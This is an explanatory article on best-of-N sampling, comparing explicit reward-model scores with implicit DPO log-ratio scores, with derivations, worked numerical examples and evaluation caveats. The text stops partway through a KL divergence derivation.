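# Best-of-N sampling with implicit and explicit reward scores

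## Picking one answer out of N from a model that is not retrained

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing it. The model answers the same prompt N times, a scoring rule scores each answer, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. OpenAI researchers were using it in its present form by 2020. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers shape language models after their initial training, still lists it among the ordinary uses of a reward model.

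The score limits how good the chosen answer can be, and there are two ways to get one. An explicit score comes from a reward model, a network trained to give an answer a number. An implicit score comes from two ordinary language models, an original and a further-trained copy, and measures how much more probable the answer is under the copy than under the original. Both scores often come from the same human judgments, but the highest-scoring answer among the same N can differ between them.

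### The procedure

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and best-of-N depends on that variation.

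Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the model that generates the answers and $s$ for the score.

1. Draw N candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. Compute the score $s(x, y_i)$ of each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \underset{i = 1,\dots,N}{\arg\max}\; s(x, y_i)$$

Suppose N is 4 and the scores are 0.2, 1.7, −0.4 and 1.1. The user gets the second answer, which scored highest, and the other three are discarded. Doubling all four scores, or adding ten to each, would not change the result, because only the order matters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) count among the method's advantages that it works with any score that ranks answers sensibly, whatever the scale.

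Best-of-N sampling helps only if the candidates differ. Developers control how much they vary with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so all N candidates are identical. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less probable tokens. Stiennon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

Selection also cannot return an answer that the base model never produced, so a model that does better with a single guess may still be a worse source of candidates. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters on school mathematics. The share of problems it solved with a single guess kept rising with training, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes over the data and then fell sharply, because the model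 had become overconfident and its guesses too similar. The researchers therefore stopped training after two passes.

### Which model does what

The base model generates the candidates, and its weights never change. That is its only job here.

The implicit score comes from a reference model and a tuned model, which are the same language model before and after a round of training. During selection, neither model generates answers; each only computes how probable a finished candidate is.

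The reward model supplies the explicit score. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Lambert distinguishes this standard kind, which scores a complete answer, from process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and from value functions, which estimate how much reward is still to come from an unfinished answer. These types overlap in practice. For example, Cobbe and colleagues built a "verifier" that outputs, after every token, the probability that the solution will turn out correct, and they described it as a value function over tokens.

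The scoring models do not need to match the base model in size or family. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) drew candidates from two base models, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Dolly (3 billion), and ranked them with reward models that other groups had trained. Cobbe and colleagues varied the two sizes separately and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse cues to tell solutions apart, without checking the reasoning thoroughly.

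### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for which answer a person (or, increasingly, another language model) preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political offices change hands and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

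The label is relative. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the preferred one is only less bad. The label is also noisy. In the data that Stiennon and colleagues collected, two labellers comparing the same pair of summaries agreed 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To turn such labels into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

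$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A in about 73% of comparisons. With equal rewards the prediction is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95%.

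During training, the reward model scores both answers of a pair, the formula converts the difference into a predicted probability for the human label, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the observed labels more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability. In the example above, it is 0.31 if the labeller preferred A and 1.31 if the labeller preferred B, so a confident wrong prediction gets a much larger penalty than a confident correct one.

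The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as rewards of 2 and 1. Preference pairs therefore cannot fix the absolute level of a reward. Liu and colleagues treat this as an identifiability problem that calls for either a normalising convention or reading the rewards only as a ranking. Best-of-N already uses only the ranking of answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all their rewards does not change which answer it picks.

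### How experiments judge the answer that comes out

To test whether a score picks out good answers, an experimenter needs a separate measure of quality, usually called the gold reward. Sometimes the gold reward is known exactly because the experimenter also used it to produce the preference labels. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had a model continue film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier both to produce the labels and to measure the results. In school mathematics, the gold reward is whether the final number is right, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning occasionally counts as correct.

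For open-ended chat neither option is available, so researchers often use a strong reward model as the gold standard and test weaker ones against it. Jinnai and colleagues used a model called Eurus this way. The rankings by their three weaker reward models correlated with the ranking by Eurus at only 0.32 to 0.40, where 1 means an identical order. Eurus is the gold standard only for the purposes of the experiment, and it makes errors too.

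A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a method's answer to a fixed alternative, such as a summary written by a person. The judge is now usually a language model, since people are slow and expensive. Judges tend to like long answers, so a method can raise its win rate by producing more words. Asking the judge to consider conciseness can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from their new method with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the new method's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt asked which summary was better and more concise, but only 47% of the time, reversing the result, when the prompt asked only which was better.

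A length-controlled win rate tries to remove the effect of length. Stiennon and colleagues used an early version of this. They fitted a statistical model that predicted each human preference from which systems had produced the two summaries and how much longer one was than the other, then used it to predict preferences between summaries of equal length. The correction lowered the preference for their trained models over human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for their larger model.

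KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, not the quality of the answers. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. For a model that used to answer a question with "yes" and "no" equally often and now answers "yes" nine times in ten, it is 0.37. Best-of-N has a nonzero KL divergence even though the model's weights are unchanged, because the answers that reach the user are no longer a fair sample of what the base model generates. Stiennon and colleagues report 1.2 for best-of-8 and 5.2 for best-of-512, against 14 and 18 for their final models trained by reinforcement learning. By this measure, best-of-N fits their description of it as a mildly optimised version of the original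 model.

### Where the method came from

The basic idea is slightly older than the name. Cobbe and colleagues credit Nichols and others, who in 2020 had a language model propose several continuations of a story and ranked them with a model trained on crowd workers' preferences.

In the same year, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N in their work on summarising Reddit posts. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights step by step so that its answers earn more reward. As a simple alternative, they sampled N summaries, scored them with the reward model and kept the highest-scoring one. They used the results to collect more comparisons from their labellers and to study the effects of optimising heavily against an imperfect score, with N as high as 2,048.

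A year later, Cobbe and colleagues made the method central to their work on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew 100 solutions from versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, and returned the one that the verifier scored highest. They estimated that this improved on ordinary fine-tuning by roughly as much as using a model 30 times larger would have.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, then compared selection and retraining using the same reward model for both. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against that reward model, the figure was 58%, and combining it with selection brought no significant benefit over selection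 alone. The comparison is not quite fair, since selection used 64 times as many attempts per question, which Nakano and colleagues name as one likely reason for the result. Another reason is specific to web search, where 64 attempts visit many more websites and the reward model can then compare what they found.

All these scores were explicit. The implicit score came in 2023 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues developed to train a language model on preference pairs without first building a reward model. They showed that the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula can be written in terms of the probabilities that the tuned and reference models give to an answer. A model trained this way therefore contains a reward function. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that people often miss this and think DPO only trains a model to answer.

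In their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-N only as a baseline for DPO, and they scored the candidates with a separate, explicit reward model rather than their implicit reward. Later work used the log-ratio from a DPO-trained model to rank another model's answers.

### Why select instead of retraining

Training a large model takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on a model with 6.7 billion parameters, which was small even by 2021 standards. Best-of-N sampling requires training only the scoring model, which can be much smaller than the base model. If preferences change, for example because a company has new rules or users, only the scoring model has to change. Jinnai and colleagues list this among the method's main advantages.

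Users often cannot retrain a model because its owner does not release the weights. Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. Best-of-N still works with these models because it needs only the base model's answers.

Retraining takes a lot of computation once, after which the model generates one answer per question, whereas best-of-N has to generate and score N answers per question for as long as the system runs. Rafailov and colleagues thought this made best-of-N impractical even for moderate N, while Nakano and colleagues accepted the extra computation at N = 64. Which view is right depends on how many questions there are and how much a better answer is worth. If the score is faulty, a larger N can also make the chosen answers worse (over-optimisation).

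Users can also compute the implicit score when the base model is available only through an interface. The score uses probabilities from the tuned and reference models, so users need to be able to run only those two. Both can be small open models on the user's own machine, even when the text they score comes from a much larger model elsewhere.

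## How the implicit and explicit scores are computed

An explicit score should track quality because the reward model is trained on judgments of quality. It is less obvious why the implicit score should, since it is only the difference between an answer's log-probabilities under the tuned and reference models. The reason comes from a formula for the ideal result of preference training.

### From a training objective to a log-ratio

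Developers who train a language model on preferences usually want it to earn a high reward without moving far from the model they started with. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the second condition. A reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, and a language model trained for reward alone can collapse into giving one high-scoring answer every time. For a single prompt $x$, the usual objective is

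$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how much reward a given amount of movement costs. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

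The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides these products by their total, $Z(x)$, known as the partition function, so that the results add up to 1.

To check that nothing does better than $\pi^{*}$, take logarithms (natural ones, here and below) and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

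Now put this expression into the objective in place of $r$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers from $\pi$, so the reference terms cancel and the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^{*}$.

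This solution gives the best model for a given reward, and researchers knew it before 2023. Rafailov and colleagues then solved the equation for $r$, the reward for which a given model would be the best one. That reward is a log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the reference model gives them equally often. The reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $\beta$ is 1. Then $Z$ is $0.5e + 0.5$, or about 1.86, and the optimal model answers "yes" 73% of the time. The rewards can also be recovered from the two models. The log-ratio is $\log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$ for "yes" and $\log(0.27/0.5) = -0.62$ for "no", and adding $\log Z = 0.62$ to each gives the rewards, 1 and 0. Even without adding $\log Z$, the log-ratios differ by 1, as the rewards do.

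Preference training needs only such differences. DPO puts the log-ratio in place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers in a pair have the same prompt. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the penalty for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

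DPO training changes only the tuned model. The training code, which Lambert reproduces, already computes the implicit score of each answer in the pair as $\beta$ times the difference in log-probabilities.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes another way, besides DPO, to get a usable pair of models. One can train a language model on an existing reward function, by any method, and take the log-ratio between the trained model and its starting point. If the training came close to the optimum, the log-ratio recovers the reward up to the prompt term.

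### Ranking the candidates for one prompt

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every candidate, and $\beta$ is a positive factor common to all of them. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it can ignore both. What remains is

$$s_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is convenient because computing $Z(x)$ exactly is infeasible. It is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different answers of 20 tokens each.

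$\beta$ still affects how far the tuned model moves in training and how strongly the score favours one answer over another. If two candidates have log-ratios of 3 and 1, the first ranks higher whether $\beta$ is 1 or 0.1, the value Zhou and colleagues used in their DPO training. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people prefer the first 88% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and only 55% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

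Dropping $Z(x)$ does not change how answers to the same prompt are ranked, but it means that scores for different prompts are not comparable. In the yes/no example, rewards of 11 and 10 would have led to the same optimal model as rewards of 1 and 0, and so to the same log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that, under mild assumptions, each set of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one that is a log-ratio. A user therefore cannot conclude that an answer with an implicit score of 5 on one question is better than an answer with a score of 2 on another, or set one cut-off below which the system should refuse to answer.

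Training on absolute labels does not fully remove this limit. In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one version of the implicit score on single solutions marked right or wrong, rather than on pairs, so that $\sigma(\beta \times \text{log-ratio})$ acted as the predicted probability that a solution is right. But the log-ratio still measures how much training changed an answer's probability, and the tuned model's probabilities must add up to 1. If 99% of the reference model's answers to an easy question are right, the tuned model can raise that share to 100% at most, which makes the right answers about 1% more probable on average. Their log-ratios then average no more than about 0.01, and the predicted probability stays close to 0.5 for answers that are almost certainly right.

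### Adding up tokens

Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the implicit score is a sum of differences:

$$s_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token in position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each of the two models processes the prompt and the finished candidate once. At every position it computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the program looks up the probability of the token that appears there. If the tuned model gives that token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.20, the token adds $\log 1.5 = 0.41$ to the sum. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10, the token subtracts 0.69. The marker that ends the answer is also a token, so the sum reflects whether training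 made the answer more or less likely to stop where it does.

A base model from another family often splits text into tokens differently, so its token IDs don't match the scoring models' vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues therefore convert each candidate back to text and encode it again with that vocabulary. The tuned and reference models must share a vocabulary so that every term in the sum compares the same token, and they normally do because they are two versions of one model.

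The sum does not include the base model's own probabilities. Emulated fine-tuning, a related method, changes how a large model writes by adding a small pair's log-ratio to the large model's log-probabilities at each token, so it needs those probabilities and a vocabulary common to all three models. In best-of-N, the base model affects the result only through the candidates it generates. Zhou and colleagues describe the procedure as maximising the small pair's log-ratio without moving too far from the base model. Sampling a limited number of candidates from the base model enforces that limit, so the distance does not have to be computed.

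The choice of reference model matters because the score rewards whatever changed between the reference and the tuned model. In their experiments on film reviews and summaries, Zhou and colleagues first trained a small model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then used the result as the reference and applied DPO. The first stage mostly taught the format of an answer. If they had used the original untrained model as the reference, the log-ratio would also have rewarded candidates for looking like the right type of answer. They leave open whether the original model would still work as the reference in tasks with only one stage of training.

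### What the derivation does not guarantee

The equation for $r$ is exact for the optimal model. A real model is tuned with limited training on a limited set of pairs, and its log-ratio matches people's preferences only as far as that training succeeded. In best-of-N, the candidates often come from a third model, larger than the scoring pair and from another family, whose answers may look little like anything in the preference data. We cannot derive from the equation how accurate the log-ratio is on such answers. Rafailov and colleagues listed as an open question how DPO models behave on unfamiliar inputs, compared with learning from an explicit reward.

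The DPO penalty depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair, and that gap can widen while both answers become less probable. Lambert describes this as a common pattern, in which the rejected answer's probability falls further. The lost probability moves to text that was in neither answer, so some of that text gets a positive log-ratio even though no one labelled it as good. Lambert adds that the practical effect is not well understood. A model that answers users directly might start writing this text. In best-of-N, another model writes the answers, so the concern is that the scoring pair might rank such text too high.

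### The score of an unfinished answer

The token sum can stop at any point, which gives a score for the beginning of an answer. Zhou and colleagues treat each token as a separate decision to derive exactly what this partial score means for the optimal model.

Write $y'$ for an unfinished answer and $V^{*}(x,y')$ for its value: the reward that the optimal model will earn on average if it continues from there, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model that it will build up on the way. $V^{*}(x)$ is the same quantity before the first token. The solution for whole answers has a counterpart for single tokens. At each position, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability for the next token by the exponential of the resulting change in value, divided by $\beta$. So for any token except the last,

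$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = V^{*}(x, y_{\le t}) - V^{*}(x, y_{<t})$$

Add these up from the first token to the end of $y'$. Every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends survive:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} = V^{*}(x,y') - V^{*}(x)$$

Multiplying the partial score by $\beta$ gives the change in expected value since the prompt, $V^{*}(x,y') - V^{*}(x)$. For a finished answer, the reward $r(x,y)$ replaces $V^{*}(x,y')$. The result matches the formula for whole answers because $V^{*}(x)$, the best achievable value of the objective, equals $\beta \log Z(x)$.

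Suppose answers have two tokens and $\beta$ is 1. The first token is "a" or "b", the second is "c" or "d", and the reference model chooses between the two options with equal probability each time. The answer "ac" has a reward of 2, and the other three have a reward of 0. The value is 0.95 before the first token. It rises to 1.43 after "a", because "ac" is still possible, and falls to 0 after "b". The partial score is the change in value, which is 0.48 for "a" and −0.95 for "b". The optimal model starts with "a" 81% of the time, and $\log(0.81/0.5)$ is also 0.48, which matches the partial score for "a".

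An ordinary reward model is trained only on complete answers, so it doesn't provide similar scores for partial ones. Zhou and colleagues use the partial scores to drop weak candidates early and branch out from stronger ones. Best-of-N is the special case of their method that compares candidates only after all of them are complete.

### An identity that holds for any two models

The result above assumes an optimal tuned model. Yuan and colleagues prove a related statement that assumes almost nothing. Take any two language models with the same vocabulary, and define the reward of a complete answer as their log-ratio times $\beta$:

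$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Then the score of a beginning $y'$ satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y')}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{r_\theta(x, y'z)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

where $z$ is a continuation that completes the answer. In words: let the reference model finish the answer in every possible way, take the exponential of each finished answer's reward divided by $\beta$, average the results, and take $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average. The outcome is the score that the beginning already had.

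Yuan and colleagues prove this by induction, working backwards from the last token. It also follows directly. By definition, $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the complete answer, and each probability splits into a part for the beginning and a part for the continuation. The average is therefore

$$\sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y')\, \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y' \mid x)\; \pi_{\text{tuned}}(z \mid x,y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{tuned}}(z \mid x,y')$$

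The reference model's probability for the continuation cancels. The sum on the right is 1 because the tuned model's probabilities for all continuations add up to 1. Taking $\beta$ times the logarithm finishes the proof. The proof requires only that both models eventually end their answers and that the reference model assigns nonzero probability to everything the tuned model can write.

In Yuan and colleagues' equation, the partial score is an exponential average of the final reward, which gives extra weight to the best continuations, although they describe it as an exact expectation. In the two-token example, the continuations after "a" have rewards of 2 and 0 and are equally probable. Their plain average is 1, while their exponential average is 1.93 with $\beta = 0.1$, 1.43 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.05 with $\beta = 10$. Yuan and colleagues prove that, for a given reward, the exponential average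 lies between the plain average and the maximum, approaching the plain average as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. They hope that this makes the partial score more accurate than two common sampling-based estimates, one of which they expect to be too high and the other too low. That is plausible, but the bounds do not establish it, because all three quantities are computed from the same $r_\theta$ and will be wrong if it is wrong.

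The proof does not depend on training, preferences or quality. The identity would hold exactly even if the tuned model were just the reference model with random noise added to its weights, although the scores would then be worthless. The proof shows that the score of a beginning is always consistent with the scores of the complete answers that could follow from it. Only experiments can show whether those scores correspond to good answers. *From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up to DPO by Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn, contains a similar result with the same limit. It shows that every language model's outputs form the optimal Q-function (a rating of each possible next token by the value it leads to) for some reward function, but that could be a reward function nobody wants.

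### A reward head on a language model

The standard explicit score starts from the same kind of network. A language model converts the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers, its hidden state. The layer that developers replace to make a reward model is a large table with one row per token in the vocabulary, which turns the hidden state into next-token probabilities. The new layer, the linear head, is a single row of weights. The score is the sum of the products of the two lists:

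$$s_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle = \sum_{i} u_i\, h_i$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden state after the last token of the answer and $u$ is the head. If each had three numbers instead of thousands, a hidden state of (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and a head of (1.0, 0.3, 0.4) would give a score of 0.94.

Training for the explicit score adjusts the linear head and the rest of the network together to minimise the Bradley-Terry penalty on preference pairs. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress that the implicit and explicit scores can be trained from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same penalty. They differ only in the last step, where the implicit score uses a log-ratio and the explicit score uses a linear head. The paper nonetheless finds that the two generalise differently to new answers.

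The explicit score requires one model at selection time, while the implicit score requires two. The explicit score also does not have to satisfy the constraint that probabilities add up to 1, so a reward model can give high scores to every answer to an easy question. It may not do so reliably, however, because preference pairs do not determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Developers often shift the scores to average zero over the training data, but this sets a single overall level and does not make scores comparable across prompts.

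The head could also score a partial answer, since there is a hidden state after every token. But the training loss depended only on the scores of complete answers, so a partial answer's score has no defined meaning.

### Value models

A value model fills that gap with a second round of training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, used a method known as FUDGE. They first trained an ordinary reward model on preference pairs. Then they trained a second network to predict, from every beginning of an answer, the reward that the reward model gives to the whole. The penalty for one answer is

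$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

An answer of 100 tokens therefore supplies 100 training examples, all with the same target. The first few tokens don't determine how the answer will end, so the network minimizes squared error by predicting the mean reward of the answers that begin with those tokens. If the same opening leads to final rewards of 1, 2 and 6 in the training data, the best prediction after that opening is 3.

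Liu, Zhou and colleagues use $V^{*}$ for both the value behind the implicit score and the value that the FUDGE network approximates, but the two are not quite the same. The FUDGE prediction is a plain average over the answers in the training data, whoever wrote them. The implicit value is an exponential average over the reference model's continuations. In the two-token example, if the training answers are drawn from the reference model, the opening "a" would have a value of 1 under FUDGE and 1.43 under the implicit calculation.

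Of the value model's predictions, best-of-N uses only the one for the complete answer. Nothing remains uncertain at that point, so the prediction should equal the reward model's score. Liu, Zhou and colleagues use this final prediction as the explicit score when they compare best-of-N with implicit and explicit scores. Because the value model is trained to copy the reward model, the explicit score can contain errors from the training of both models.

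### Step scores

In mathematics, a process reward model scores each step of a solution. The training labels can come from people who mark each step as right or wrong. They can also come from sampling, as Yuan and colleagues describe, where a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step. One version labels the step as good if any attempt reaches the correct answer, and another uses the share of attempts that do. Both require a lot of generation, since labelling one 10-step solution with 8 attempts per step requires 80 completions.

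Best-of-N needs one number per candidate, so the step scores have to be combined. Three rules are common. The first takes the lowest step score, on the grounds that one bad step ruins a proof. Another multiplies the scores, as if each were an independent probability that the step is right. The last-step rule keeps only the final score, on the assumption that it already takes account of everything before it. The rules can disagree completely, as they do for these three invented solutions:

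| Solution | Step scores | Lowest | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.65, 0.95 | 0.65 | **0.62** | 0.95 |
| Third | 0.50, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.44 | **0.98** |

Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions, because every extra step with a score below 1 lowers the product. The lowest score can also fall but never rise as steps are added, though it usually falls more slowly. The last-step rule has no built-in preference for short solutions, but here it selects a solution containing a step that scores no higher than 0.5.

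The implicit score can also be divided into steps. A step's score is the partial score after it minus the partial score before it, which equals $\beta$ times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Yuan and colleagues rank each solution by its lowest step score. The step scores add up to $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole solution, but the lowest one reflects only the step where the partial score fell most, or rose least. Two experiments that both report an "implicit score" can therefore rank the same candidates differently.

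### Asking a model for a verdict

A generative verifier scores candidates using a language model without adding a new layer. The program gives the model the prompt and the candidate, asks whether the candidate is a good answer, and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues classify generative verifiers as a newer type of explicit reward model.

The verifier's score differs from the implicit score, although both use the token probabilities of a language model. The verifier's score is the probability of a single token that comes after the whole candidate. The implicit score is computed from the probabilities of the candidate's own tokens, without prompting either model to judge the candidate.

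### Three candidates and four ways to rank them

The following numbers are invented. Three candidates answer the same prompt, and a tuned model and a reference model have processed each one. The last column holds scores from a separate reward model.

| Candidate | Tokens | Tuned log-probability | Reference log-probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio per token | Explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
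| A | 30 | −42.0 | −45.0 | **3.0** | 0.100 | 0.8 |
| B | 20 | **−30.0** | −31.0 | 1.0 | 0.050 | **1.4** |
| C | 20 | −60.0 | −62.5 | 2.5 | **0.125** | 0.3 |

The implicit score selects A. Training made A about 20 times more probable ($e^{3}$), C about 12 times and B less than 3 times.

Ranking by the tuned model's log-probability alone would put B first by a wide margin. B consists of common words in a common order, and the reference model already gave it by far the highest probability of the three. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes this advantage. C is unusual text with a low probability under both models, but training raised its log-probability more than B's.

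Leaving out the reference model also changes how length affects the result. A token's log-probability is never above zero, so every additional token lowers the total, and the tuned model's log-probability tends to favour short answers. Yuan and colleagues, who also tested selection without a reference model, justify it by treating the reference as uniform, so that its log-probability is a constant that cancels. That constant cancels only between candidates of equal length. If the reference gave each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, subtracting its log-probability would add about 10.4 to the score for every token, and A would win because it has ten more tokens.

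The log-ratio does not always rise or fall with answer length, because each token can add to it or subtract from it. On text drawn from the tuned model, the average contribution per token is a KL divergence, which is positive or zero, so longer answers tend to score higher. On text drawn from the reference model, the average is the negative of a KL divergence, so longer answers tend to score lower. Candidates from a separate base model can show either pattern, depending on whether their style is closer to the tuned model or the reference model.

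Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens to correct for length selects C. However, the derivation does not apply to this average, because the reward equals $\beta$ times the total log-ratio plus a constant. Adding neutral text can also change which answer has the highest average. If C ended with ten more tokens to which both models gave identical probabilities, its log-ratio would still be 2.5, but its average would drop from 0.125 to 0.083, below A's, and C would no longer be selected. The token count also depends on the vocabulary of the scoring pair, so another pair could give a different average even if the total stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues use the plain sum.

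The reward model selects B, and its scores imply, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that people would prefer B to A about 65% of the time. The reward model's score is not a sum over tokens, so length does not automatically affect it. The model can still learn to score longer answers higher if the people who labelled the training pairs tended to choose them, because doing so reduces the training loss.

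## How much a larger N gains when the score is reliable

Doubling N doubles the compute needed to generate candidates, whichever score ranks them. How much the extra candidates help depends on how well the score's ranking agrees with true quality. The gain is easiest to calculate for a score that always ranks a prompt's candidates in order of true quality, with no ties. No real score does this, so the results are an upper bound.

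### A score that makes no mistakes

Suppose best-of-N picks one answer out of N, and the base model then generates one more answer to the same prompt. All N + 1 answers are independent draws from the same model, so each has the same chance, 1/(N + 1), of being the best of them. The selected answer loses only if the new one is the best. It therefore wins with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

This is 0.80 for N = 4, 0.94 for N = 16 and 0.98 for N = 64. Going from 16 to 64 candidates requires 48 more generations per prompt and adds about 4 percentage points.

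The KL divergence from the base model also depends only on N. Describe each answer by its percentile $u$, the share of the base model's answers that are worse. For a fresh draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N candidates has a percentile below $u$ only if all N do, which happens with probability $u^N$, so its density is $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over selected answers:

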